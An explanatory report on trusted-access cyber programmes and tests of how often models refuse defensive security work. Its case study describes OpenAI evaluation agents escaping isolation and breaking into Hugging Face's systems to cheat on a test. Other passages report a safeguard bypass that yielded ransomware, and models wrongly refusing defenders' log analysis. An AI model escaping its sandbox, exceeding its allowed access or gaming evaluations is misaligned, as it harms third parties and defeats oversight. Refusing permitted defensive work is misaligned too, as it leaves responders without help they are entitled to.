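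OpenAI's reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them. The change takes about 10 minutes to reach people who sign in through ChatGPT and up to 15 minutes to reach software that uses the API. Anyone using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a ChatGPT login must also turn on a Daybreak switch before making a request. A request may still fail if it comes from the wrong project or uses an old key. OpenAI suggests testing the setup with a trial request based on the React flaw it used as an example in May.

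These steps take minutes if the right administrator is available. At OpenAI, only an owner of the whole API organisation, not the project's owner, can change a project's Daybreak settings. If that person is asleep or the intruder has locked them out of their account, an approved company may still have to wait. A team that has already enabled and tested its access avoids this problem.

Access through a cloud platform can take longer. Organisations that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification system and get Anthropic's approval. Access to Mythos then starts about five business days later. Customers with a committed contract must also fill in a form and accept an offer in the cloud provider's marketplace. A company that is first blocked during an intrusion would therefore wait a week or more for Mythos, instead of only the two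 days for the review. Anthropic states no such delay for the Opus and Sonnet models, so these would be the better choice in an emergency.

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from various companies, doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic's programme requires by default, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can take part through Bedrock. OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock, but makes the approval decision itself.

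### Seat limits and expiring keys

Red Team Access is limited to 75 people per organisation, and Specialized Access to 25. In the Console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people. Everyone it adds must belong to the team named in the application.

This could cause trouble during a large incident, when managers often bring in staff from other departments, because adding a few people too many would make the whole team lose access. Defense Access has no default limit, so a response team that does most of its work in that tier can add people more freely. On a Team plan, access applies to every user, while Enterprise and Console customers must add each new helper to the right role or workspace.

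Until 15 December 2026, workspaces with Defense Access can use API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, they cannot use API keys at all. The two higher tiers already require organisations to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through a system the organisation already uses and receives temporary credentials. Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication, a sign-in method whose credentials a fake login page cannot capture.

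Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them, but they also make neglected tools unreliable. If a team sets up an incident-response script with an API key in November and then leaves it alone, the key will have expired by January and the script will fail if they first need it then.

OpenAI's hardware keys involve a similar trade-off between security and speed. An approved individual who loses a key can sign in with another registered method or start account recovery with a saved recovery key. Recovery includes a 48-hour security wait, which support staff cannot shorten. The wait protects the account against an intruder impersonating its owner, but it could also lock out a responder for two days if they have left both keys in a sealed-off office.

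### Working for a victim from outside

A victim that hires an outside firm needs no approval of its own, but the firm's ordinary approval may not cover work on the victim's systems. Every tier of Anthropic's programme covers only internal use, meaning work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm must first get that approval, then apply separately for each service it offers to clients.

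In the usual arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to make this second decision in about one week. A firm that made both applications in turn would therefore wait around nine days, even if Anthropic met both targets and asked no questions. Firms that skip the second application break the programme's terms and risk removal. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

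OpenAI also excludes client work from ordinary approval and directs security firms to a partner programme. It started the programme in June with GPT-5.5 under trusted access (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026) and extended it to Blue and Red in August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists incident response among the services that partners can provide. The partners, which include Accenture, IBM, PwC, NCC Group, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, keep control of the model and do not pass access on to clients. OpenAI does not say how long it takes to admit new partners.

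A victim that hires a firm that is already a partner avoids the provider's review, but needs time to find the firm, sign a contract and agree on the limits of the work. The 2025 differential-access report proposed much the same route for schools, hospitals and water utilities. That route may suit them better than applying themselves, though large consultancies may be too expensive for many of them.

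OpenAI has also provided its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik routers. After the manufacturer released fixes, the team confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had observed. OpenAI doesn't say how long the work took or how long the team had access before starting.

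### Data retention

Anthropic requires participants in its programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

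Approval for Daybreak, whether Blue or Red, doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep customers' requests and answers. A company has to request it separately for the specific API organisation. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about who is using the model and why.

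A hospital or law firm may have promised its patients or clients that no outside company will store their records. If so, it has to settle the retention terms before it uploads any logs, which may take its lawyers longer than the AI company takes to review the application. For some organisations, this will be a reason to host a model themselves.

### Blocks that remain after approval

Neither company promises approved users that blocks will stop. Anthropic warns that refusals and classifier blocks may still interrupt permitted work in any tier. OpenAI says a block may appear for several reasons, including when a request looks high-risk or is too ambiguous to complete safely. Its system may stop or slow the request, or send it to another model.

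Responders who think a block is wrong can report it, but this also takes time. OpenAI asks for the exact error message, the time, the model, the request ID and a short redacted description of the task. It also tells users not to send secrets, exploit targets or third parties' confidential data unless it asks for them through an approved channel. A responder may therefore have to explain why a request was legitimate without showing the material that would prove it.

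Anthropic has a separate form for reporting false positives. It mentioned the form in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email it sent on 2 September, before it introduced the three tiers. Anthropic told the recipient that basic test attacks and bug bounty work would no longer trigger blocks by default, but that command-and-control infrastructure, large-scale data theft and ransomware development would remain blocked.

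### What applicants have reported

Public accounts of how long approval takes are rare, and the ones below are anecdotes. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described being blocked in April while asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about new settings in the version-control program Git. The error message linked to the verification programme's application form, and approval came "a few days after registering". That is roughly in line with the current target for Defense Access, but it concerns a single applicant under the old single-level system. The September email gives no application date, so the wait cannot be worked out from it.

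Helton also found the checks weak. After approval, Claude Code wrote ransomware on request, which the approval was supposed to exclude. The test involved an older model and earlier safeguards, but it illustrates a drawback of admitting people quickly. A programme that checks applicants lightly has to rely more on its remaining blocks and on monitoring, and in this test the blocks failed.

OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts. It apologised and asked the people affected to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that the new check had found the account ineligible after more than a month of approved access. Support staff reportedly replied that they could not restore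 the earlier result.

OpenAI confirms the error, but the user is the only source for the rest of the story. The episode still matters to organisations that plan to rely on advance approval, because they could lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A team that doesn't check its access regularly may discover the loss during an incident. Both companies can also withdraw access deliberately, for example when Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies or when an individual OpenAI user turns off the required account security.

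### No published emergency route

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an emergency route for organisations already under attack. Their rules include no faster review for active incidents and no telephone number for urgent cases. They also include no temporary access while a review is pending, except that Anthropic grants a lower tier to applicants who qualify for it. OpenAI comes closest when it asks companies whose access is set up on the wrong account to mention any "timing constraints", but this helps only companies it has already approved.

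Staff at Anthropic or OpenAI may speed up an application for a customer they know. An organisation with an account manager could ask for this but can't count on it, and a small organisation may have nobody to ask. Buying access through a cloud provider doesn't avoid the review, because Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whom to approve for their own models.

An organisation can start with the standard models while it applies for approval, since both companies allow general defensive work on them. How much a responder can do with these models depends on how often their safeguards block legitimate requests.

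## Tests of how often models refuse defenders

Published false-refusal rates for security work range from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the task and how testers count refusals. Some tests count refusals by the model but not blocks by classifiers. Few tests use the kind of evidence that responders handle during an incident.

### Student defenders at a competition

In March 2026, Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI published *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They examined how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models saw each prompt without any earlier conversation. The students had permission to defend the systems, so the researchers counted every refusal as a false refusal.

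| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means tightening a system's settings. Responders do some of this during containment, so a high refusal rate for hardening requests would matter in an active incident.

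Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. They also trained programs to predict refusals. One that used only the presence of an attack-related word or a claim of authority did little better than chance. Another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, it ranked the refused one as more likely to be refused about 83% of the time. The researchers conclude that models refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to that of harmful ones. If so, a responder cannot avoid refusals simply by leaving out the word "exploit".

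Models also refused more often when prompts claimed authority. They refused 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers used a language model to remove these phrases, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that a claim of authority may signal that a request is sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

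### Weaknesses in the count

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. Some of these phrases also occur in helpful answers. For example, an answer that correctly warned a student about a "potentially malicious" file would count as a refusal, as would one explaining that a script "could be used for" stealing passwords. Such wording is especially likely in answers about malware and intrusions, so the method may have exaggerated the differences between tasks. It would also miss a uselessly vague answer that contained none of the phrases.

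Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The automatic search had classed 50% of them as refusals, but the researchers found only 35%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the answers, which implies that the search wrongly flagged about 35 answers and missed about five refusals.

Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their published rates as upper bounds, but this doesn't necessarily follow. They say they chose the 200 answers at random, but flagged answers were four times as common in the sample as in the full set, so the sample cannot be typical. Most answers in the full set were unflagged, and if the search missed a few refusals in every hundred of these, the misses could cancel out the false alarms. If the sample's error rates applied to the full set, there would be about 294 refusals, close to the 291 that the search counted. The sample contained only five misses, too few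 for a reliable estimate, but the overall rate could be roughly right even if the search flagged many of the wrong answers.

The researchers did not match the prompts with attack-related words to those without them for difficulty or risk, and students wrote the two groups for different purposes, although the paper calls them semantically equivalent. Prompts with the word "exploit" may ask for more dangerous help. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of the 11 attack-related words. The highest rate in the paper, 50% for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of authority, appears to be based on about ten prompts.

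The test of stated authority is more convincing because it compares two versions of the same tasks. Even so, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is only about 11 fewer refusals. Models can also answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, and the paper doesn't report what happened when the researchers resubmitted the original wording. The researchers counted a broad list of phrases as claims of authority, including "our network" and "competition".

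One of the paper's examples also suggests that some refusals may not have been mistakes. A student asked Llama for a tool for training competitors that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, but gave an outline when the request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" instead of a competition try-out. The student probably had an honest purpose, but the tool is for attacking, and a provider might reasonably want its model to be cautious about such requests from anyone.

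The zero refusal rate for log analysis is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers assigned each prompt to the first category it matched and checked log analysis last. A question about logs that mentioned a breach or a password therefore counted under another task. The remaining prompts were the least likely to contain anything alarming, whereas the logs at Hugging Face that hosted models blocked in July 2026 were full of real attack commands.

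The study also doesn't test trusted access, because when a student typed "I'm on the blue team", no provider had checked that claim or changed the account's safeguards. If anything, the finding strengthens the case for vetting, because it suggests that honest users gain nothing by explaining themselves in the prompt.

Campbell and colleagues also point out that a person can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but an automated agent may skip the step and report the job as finished. This has become more important since 2024. Many companies also tell their security agents, in standing instructions, that they are authorised to investigate threats. If newer models react to such statements as the older ones did, those instructions could increase refusals.

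### Results from newer models

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that newer models still refuse some harmless security work. They asked eight such models to attack dummy websites that ran on the testers' own machine but appeared at the addresses of real organisations in government, healthcare, energy or transport. Each model attempted 20 of these tasks, and most went through the set five times.

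| Model | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified their refusals by citing American computer-crime law and the real web address. These were false refusals in that no real site was at risk, but a cautious human expert might also have declined without proof of permission. The tasks were attacks, so the refusal rates do not apply to reading logs or removing malware. They are more relevant to a responder who wants to check, on the company's own public website, that a patch has closed the hole an intruder used, because that request would look much like the test tasks to the model.

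AI companies publish their own false-refusal figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model refused none of a large set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34% in the Claude app. The requests covered 16 subject areas in seven languages and were not specific to cybersecurity. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards used in normal operation, so the near-zero rates cover only refusals by the model itself.

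Those extra safeguards work in two stages on Fable 5.1. First, a small detector examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags those related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Defensive work therefore gets a second check because of its subject, and whether it is blocked depends largely on that second model.

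Anthropic also tested these filters on purely defensive conversations, which a language model selected from a sample of customers' real security-related conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says the improvement extends to incident response and containment. This test is closer to responders' work than any of the others, but Anthropic was judging its own product by its own definition of "defensive". The sample would also leave out people who had stopped using Claude for security work because of earlier blocks.

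Anthropic has reported further reductions since. Kelly, who writes for the software company Waxell, reports that Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Neither percentage gives the chance that a particular request will fail, because a 60% reduction could take the rate from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

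New releases do not always reduce false refusals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In July it relaxed one rule with Opus 5, which lets any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The change helps a company reviewing its own software more than a responder whose only evidence is an intruder's compiled program.

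OpenAI's comparison of completion rates with and without approval covered only advanced offensive work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that approved users will get classifiers that block less, and that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". In the summer, the company had described the blocking much more narrowly, classing log analysis and incident response as benign work that its filters should allow. Both statements describe how Anthropic sets its safeguards. Measuring how much approval helps a responder would require running the same incident-response tasks on approved and unapproved accounts.

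### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and security professionals began complaining almost at once. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics triggered the safeguards in early testing. Fable 5 passed those tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, wrote on X that the model refused anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post (reported in Bai, 2026, *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*).

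These are first-hand accounts by experienced people, and Lee's describes the kind of work that responders do. But neither report includes the prompts or a count of successful requests. The complaints also cover only a few days of use, because Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls on it. People who were blocked also had more reason to post about the model than people who weren't.

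Anthropic largely accepted the criticism but argued that caution let it release the model sooner. Its launch announcement had already said that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that the company would work to reduce false positives. According to Bai, Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier, also acknowledged that the safeguards were a little too sensitive at launch.

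It also reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false one must be lower. But the rate for security teams may be far higher than the average, which covers all of Anthropic's customers, most of whom were presumably not doing security work. If 3% of sessions concerned cybersecurity, the safeguards could have interrupted every one of them and the average would still have been under 5%.

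A small anonymous experiment, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some evidence against the broadest complaints. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Mentioning security evidently didn't always trigger a block. But with only 15 questions, a tester would see no blocks in about one run out of five even if the filters blocked one such question in ten. Exam questions also contain no suspicious code or stolen passwords, so they are a poor substitute for evidence from an intrusion.

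How much a block disrupts a user's work depends on how the system handles it. When Fable 5 passes a request to Opus 4.8, the user may still get a good answer from the less capable model. In the quiz experiment, which used Claude Code, blocked questions produced an error message instead. The tester warned that one such error could stop a larger job shared by several agents. A responder who left agents working through thousands of log entries overnight might find in the morning that they had stopped after the first few.

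A block can also affect later requests. PiunikaWeb reported that after Anthropic added new cyber safeguards to Claude Code in April, researchers found that it sometimes rejected even a simple follow-up message if the conversation already contained material it had flagged as a violation. They had to start a new session. A responder who did so would lose the context built up during the investigation and have to paste in the same hostile evidence, which might be blocked again.

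Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards before later loosening them. It restored the model on 1 July with a new classifier, which it had trained after Amazon researchers found a way round the old one. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to it-daily, developers then reported blocks on ordinary programming work when their files contained words such as "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". The June complaints describe the first version of a system that Anthropic has since changed several times, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Fable 5.2 blocks a responder today.

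### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would give the same incident-response tasks to a current model through an ordinary account and a vetted one, with everything else identical. The difference in results would show how much approval helps a responder. Running the tasks only on an ordinary account would show how much of the work someone could do without approval.

The tasks should include the material that leads to refusals in practice, such as logs with real attack commands, malicious files and an intruder's scripts. A possible starting point is *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which contains questions on analysing computer memory, malware and network traffic. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of its questions on how malicious code runs. The questions have known answers, so testers could tell whether a model was unable to solve a problem or declined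 to try. Testers would need to add containment and recovery tasks, and to let each investigation run over many messages, because earlier evidence may affect how a model responds to later requests.

People who don't know which account produced an answer should judge whether it was complete, partial or useless. The testers should record refusals, classifier blocks and switches to an older model separately, because each needs a different remedy. Running every prompt several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Adding a claim of authority to half of the prompts would repeat the most surprising part of the Scale AI study under better conditions.

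Tests would be most useful if they measured the share of investigations that blocks disrupted and the time responders lost. Even a low block rate per request can disrupt most investigations. If each request has an independent 5% chance of being blocked, a responder who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of at least one block. A block that takes two minutes to get around by rephrasing is a nuisance, but one that keeps the team from finding a stolen key could leave the intruder with access for another day.

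The test would also need requests from simulated attackers that closely resemble the defensive ones. Otherwise a model with no safeguards would get a perfect score. The ratings of offensive risk and defensive benefit that Linder and colleagues propose could help testers match the two sets and avoid comparing easy defensive questions with obviously criminal ones.

Such a test would need about 430 requests on each type of account, ordinary and vetted, to detect a fall in the block rate from 10% to 5% by the usual statistical standards. It would need fewer if testers sent the same requests from both types of account and compared the results in pairs. An outside team could test ordinary accounts now, but would need a provider's permission to test vetted ones. Testers would also have to repeat the test regularly, because a provider can adjust its filters at any time without releasing a new model.

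## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, a company of about 250 people, tried to use hosted models to investigate an intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team instead did the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face published a first account within days. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack.

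Hugging Face and the company responsible for the attack have both published dates and details of the intrusion, although only Hugging Face has described the blocked requests. Most complaints about safeguards, by contrast, concern routine work and come from one side.

### An evaluation that reached another company's systems

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks built from real vulnerabilities, to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model that the company never meant to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that screen requests on its public services so that it could measure their full capabilities.

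The models worked as agents, which carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one. OpenAI launched about 1,200 of them, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet, but some got out. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the test answers and broke into its production systems (the live systems behind its public service) to get them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

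The two companies' timelines begin on different dates. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Many of the early actions took place outside Hugging Face, while the agents were escaping from the test and setting up a way to send commands. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. The later date is fairer for judging the response, because Hugging Face could hardly have contained an intruder that had not yet reached it.

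| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluations get out to the public internet |
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off network access; the last recorded action follows at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and describes its log analysis |
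| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role and announces Hugging Face's admission to its trusted-access programme |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |
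| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on a single production server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers). They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

### How Hugging Face noticed

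Hugging Face detected the intrusion through the AI-assisted triage it already ran on its security alerts. A language model separated likely threats from everyday noise, and connections between several of the remaining signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that this had happened "earlier this week". The security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, so the detection probably came that day, about two days after the agents first compromised a production server.

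Several security tools picked up signals during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a detailed summary by the IT company noze. The system failed to raise the priority of those alerts, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while the agents were active. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

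The longest documented delay on Hugging Face's side was the two days when the defenders had no investigation under way. Looser safeguards on hosted models would not have helped during that time, because the defenders had no work for them to block.

Some news reports also credited the open-weight model with detecting the attack. Fortune (2026) wrote on 20 July that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to detect the attack and understand its scope. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face credits that model only with the later forensic analysis and does not name the model that did the triage.

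### The blocked log analysis

The team now had to find out what the agents had done. Its record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, so it decided to use its own AI agents to read them. It first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of the intruder's commands and code.

Hugging Face did not name the models in its disclosure, but the names came out over the following days. Yacine Jernite, whom Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* describes as the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the team had tried Anthropic's Fable 5, among others. According to noze, the technical timeline of 27 July named Claude Opus and Fable and criticised their safeguards for not distinguishing between analysing an exploit and launching one. The newsletter article *OpenAI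 Models Hack Hugging Face* names the same two models.

Both are Anthropic models. The original disclosure used the plural "providers", so another company's model may also have blocked the team, but these accounts don't name one. The case is therefore weaker evidence about hosted models in general than the early headlines suggested, and may mostly show how one company's safeguards worked in one month.

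The timing was also unfavourable, because about two weeks earlier Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back with the classifier that flagged more harmless requests. Fable 5's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 did not help the responders if Opus also refused the material, as the timeline apparently reports.

These blocks look like mistakes under Anthropic's own categories, which class log analysis and incident response as benign. Hugging Face has published no log of its requests and the responses, so outsiders cannot check how well the requests fitted those categories, or whether the models themselves refused or a classifier blocked them. The number of failed requests is also unclear. Mint writes that the safeguards blocked "several", while Hugging Face says only that the approach did not work. Sending the logs in smaller pieces might have got more of them through, or it might have wasted more time.

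### What GLM-5.2 found

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had released in June. The team ran a compressed version on its own infrastructure, according to noze, though even that version needs far more computing power than most security teams can spare.

Analysis agents based on GLM-5.2 went through the full record of the attack. Hugging Face says they produced a timeline, listed indicators of compromise, mapped the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. According to noze, the team also used the model to decode messages and files that the attacking agents had disguised, and to build a tool for examining their traces.

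Decoding the traffic probably mattered most for the company's safety. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as keys and passwords, that the team recovered after decoding. Without decoding, the team would have had an incomplete list of credentials to revoke. Hugging Face also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, which would have covered some of those the search missed, but a company can replace secrets faster and with less disruption if it knows which ones the intruder has.

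Hugging Face says it completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This is plausible, because the later timeline groups the attack into about 6,280 clusters of related actions, and a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 100 hours. But the company gives no start or finish time for the analysis, and nobody repeated it by hand for comparison. The claim also compares AI only with manual work, so it doesn't show whether a hosted model would have been faster or slower than GLM-5.2 if it had done the work. Jernite told CNBC that the attempt with hosted models had been unsuccessful, slower and more expensive, but Mint's report of the interview includes no numbers.

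Running the model in-house also kept all the attack data, including the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's own systems. The company noticed this advantage only after making the switch.

### Did the switch delay the response?

Cisco Talos says in *The safety penalty* that having to change models delayed Hugging Face's response. Some delay is almost certain, because the team spent time on requests that failed and then had to get another model working. The company's disclosure mentions no delay, and Jernite said the team "quickly switched". Neither gives the time of the first blocked request or of GLM-5.2's first useful answer.

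The dates set a rough limit on the delay. Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July and had reported by 16 July that its agents had worked through the full log. If the log analysis began after the cut-off, the failed attempts, the switch and the main analysis all took place within about three days. Within that period, the delay could have been twenty minutes or most of a day. Cisco Talos's statement is a reasonable inference, but the first-hand accounts don't establish that the delay was long enough to matter.

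Whether it mattered depends partly on what the team had already contained. Jernite told CNBC that the company used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack "very quickly". EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that the model was used for forensic review after containment. In OpenAI's account, which falls between the two, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun both containment and forensic reconstruction when OpenAI's staff got in touch.

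The team almost certainly finished analysing the full log after it cut the connection on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's daily totals, as reproduced by noze, the attacking agents had carried out 16,483 of the actions in the reconstruction by the end of 12 July. If the disclosure and the timeline count events in the same way, a log of more than 17,000 events must extend well into 13 July. The team may have examined part of the log earlier, which could be what Jernite meant.

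After cutting the connection, the team still had to revoke the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines to complete the containment, and it needed the log analysis to know where to look. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data, so the incident was still active in the sense used here. The blocked requests probably came too late to affect how soon the team cut the agents off, but they probably did affect how soon it knew what the agents had taken.

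The intruder's behaviour also limited the harm from any lost time. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, said the agents had made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a test mode, which simulates an action without carrying it out (Fortune 2026). The agents were looking for the answers to a test and avoided breaking things. A ransomware gang with the same access might have started encrypting servers on the Saturday night, and Hugging Face's experience is little guide to how much damage the delay from a blocked request would do in that case.

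### Admission to OpenAI's programme

After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber. It announced this on 21 July, in the statement disclosing its own role in the intrusion. An update on 28 July mentions Hugging Face's admission to the programme again and could be mistaken for the first announcement.

Hugging Face most likely received access on 20 or 21 July, at least a week after the cut-off and several days after it had described its finished log analysis. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, and it discovered the connection on 20 July. Around the time of the announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on X that the company had spent the past 24 hours working closely with OpenAI's team.

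If that reading is right, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme within about a day of learning that its own models had attacked the company. This is evidence that the usual checks can be done quickly when a provider wants to. But OpenAI had strong reason to hurry, senior people at both companies were already talking, and nobody had to verify that Hugging Face was the victim. A hospital breached by an unknown gang would have none of these advantages.

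OpenAI said the access was meant to help Hugging Face improve its defences using OpenAI's models. That can include much valuable work after a breach, such as searching for the next weakness before someone else finds it, but the access did not help with the original log analysis.

Neither company said in its statement whether Hugging Face had applied to a trusted-access programme before or during the incident. OpenAI wrote that it had "brought" the company in, without mentioning an application. Hugging Face said that the safeguards had limited its choice of models in a way it "did not anticipate", which suggests that it had not applied, since a company that had already sought an exemption would presumably have expected blocks. Hugging Face also said that it was passing its experience on to the providers concerned, which is feedback rather than a request for access. On the public evidence,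 Hugging Face probably had no application pending, and the case cannot show how a provider would have handled one.

Hugging Face was admitted to OpenAI's programme, but the blocked models it later named were Anthropic's. Earlier admission would have given the team a different hosted model to try, without changing the safeguards on Claude.

### The dispute over preparation

Responding to the incident on X, Delangue wrote that all defenders "need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones", and he objected to reserving such models for a selected few. The technology investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, also blamed the restrictions placed on American models, in posts covered by SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology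 consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, argued that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage as long as attackers can still get capable models elsewhere.

The machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch disagreed, replying that Hugging Face could have enrolled in a trusted-access programme beforehand and that the blocked analysis took place after the company had contained the attack.

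The chronology largely supports the second point, although the team still needed the analysis to find stolen credentials. Kirsch was also right that programmes existed, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking applicants by April. An established company with its own security staff would have been a reasonable candidate for either programme.

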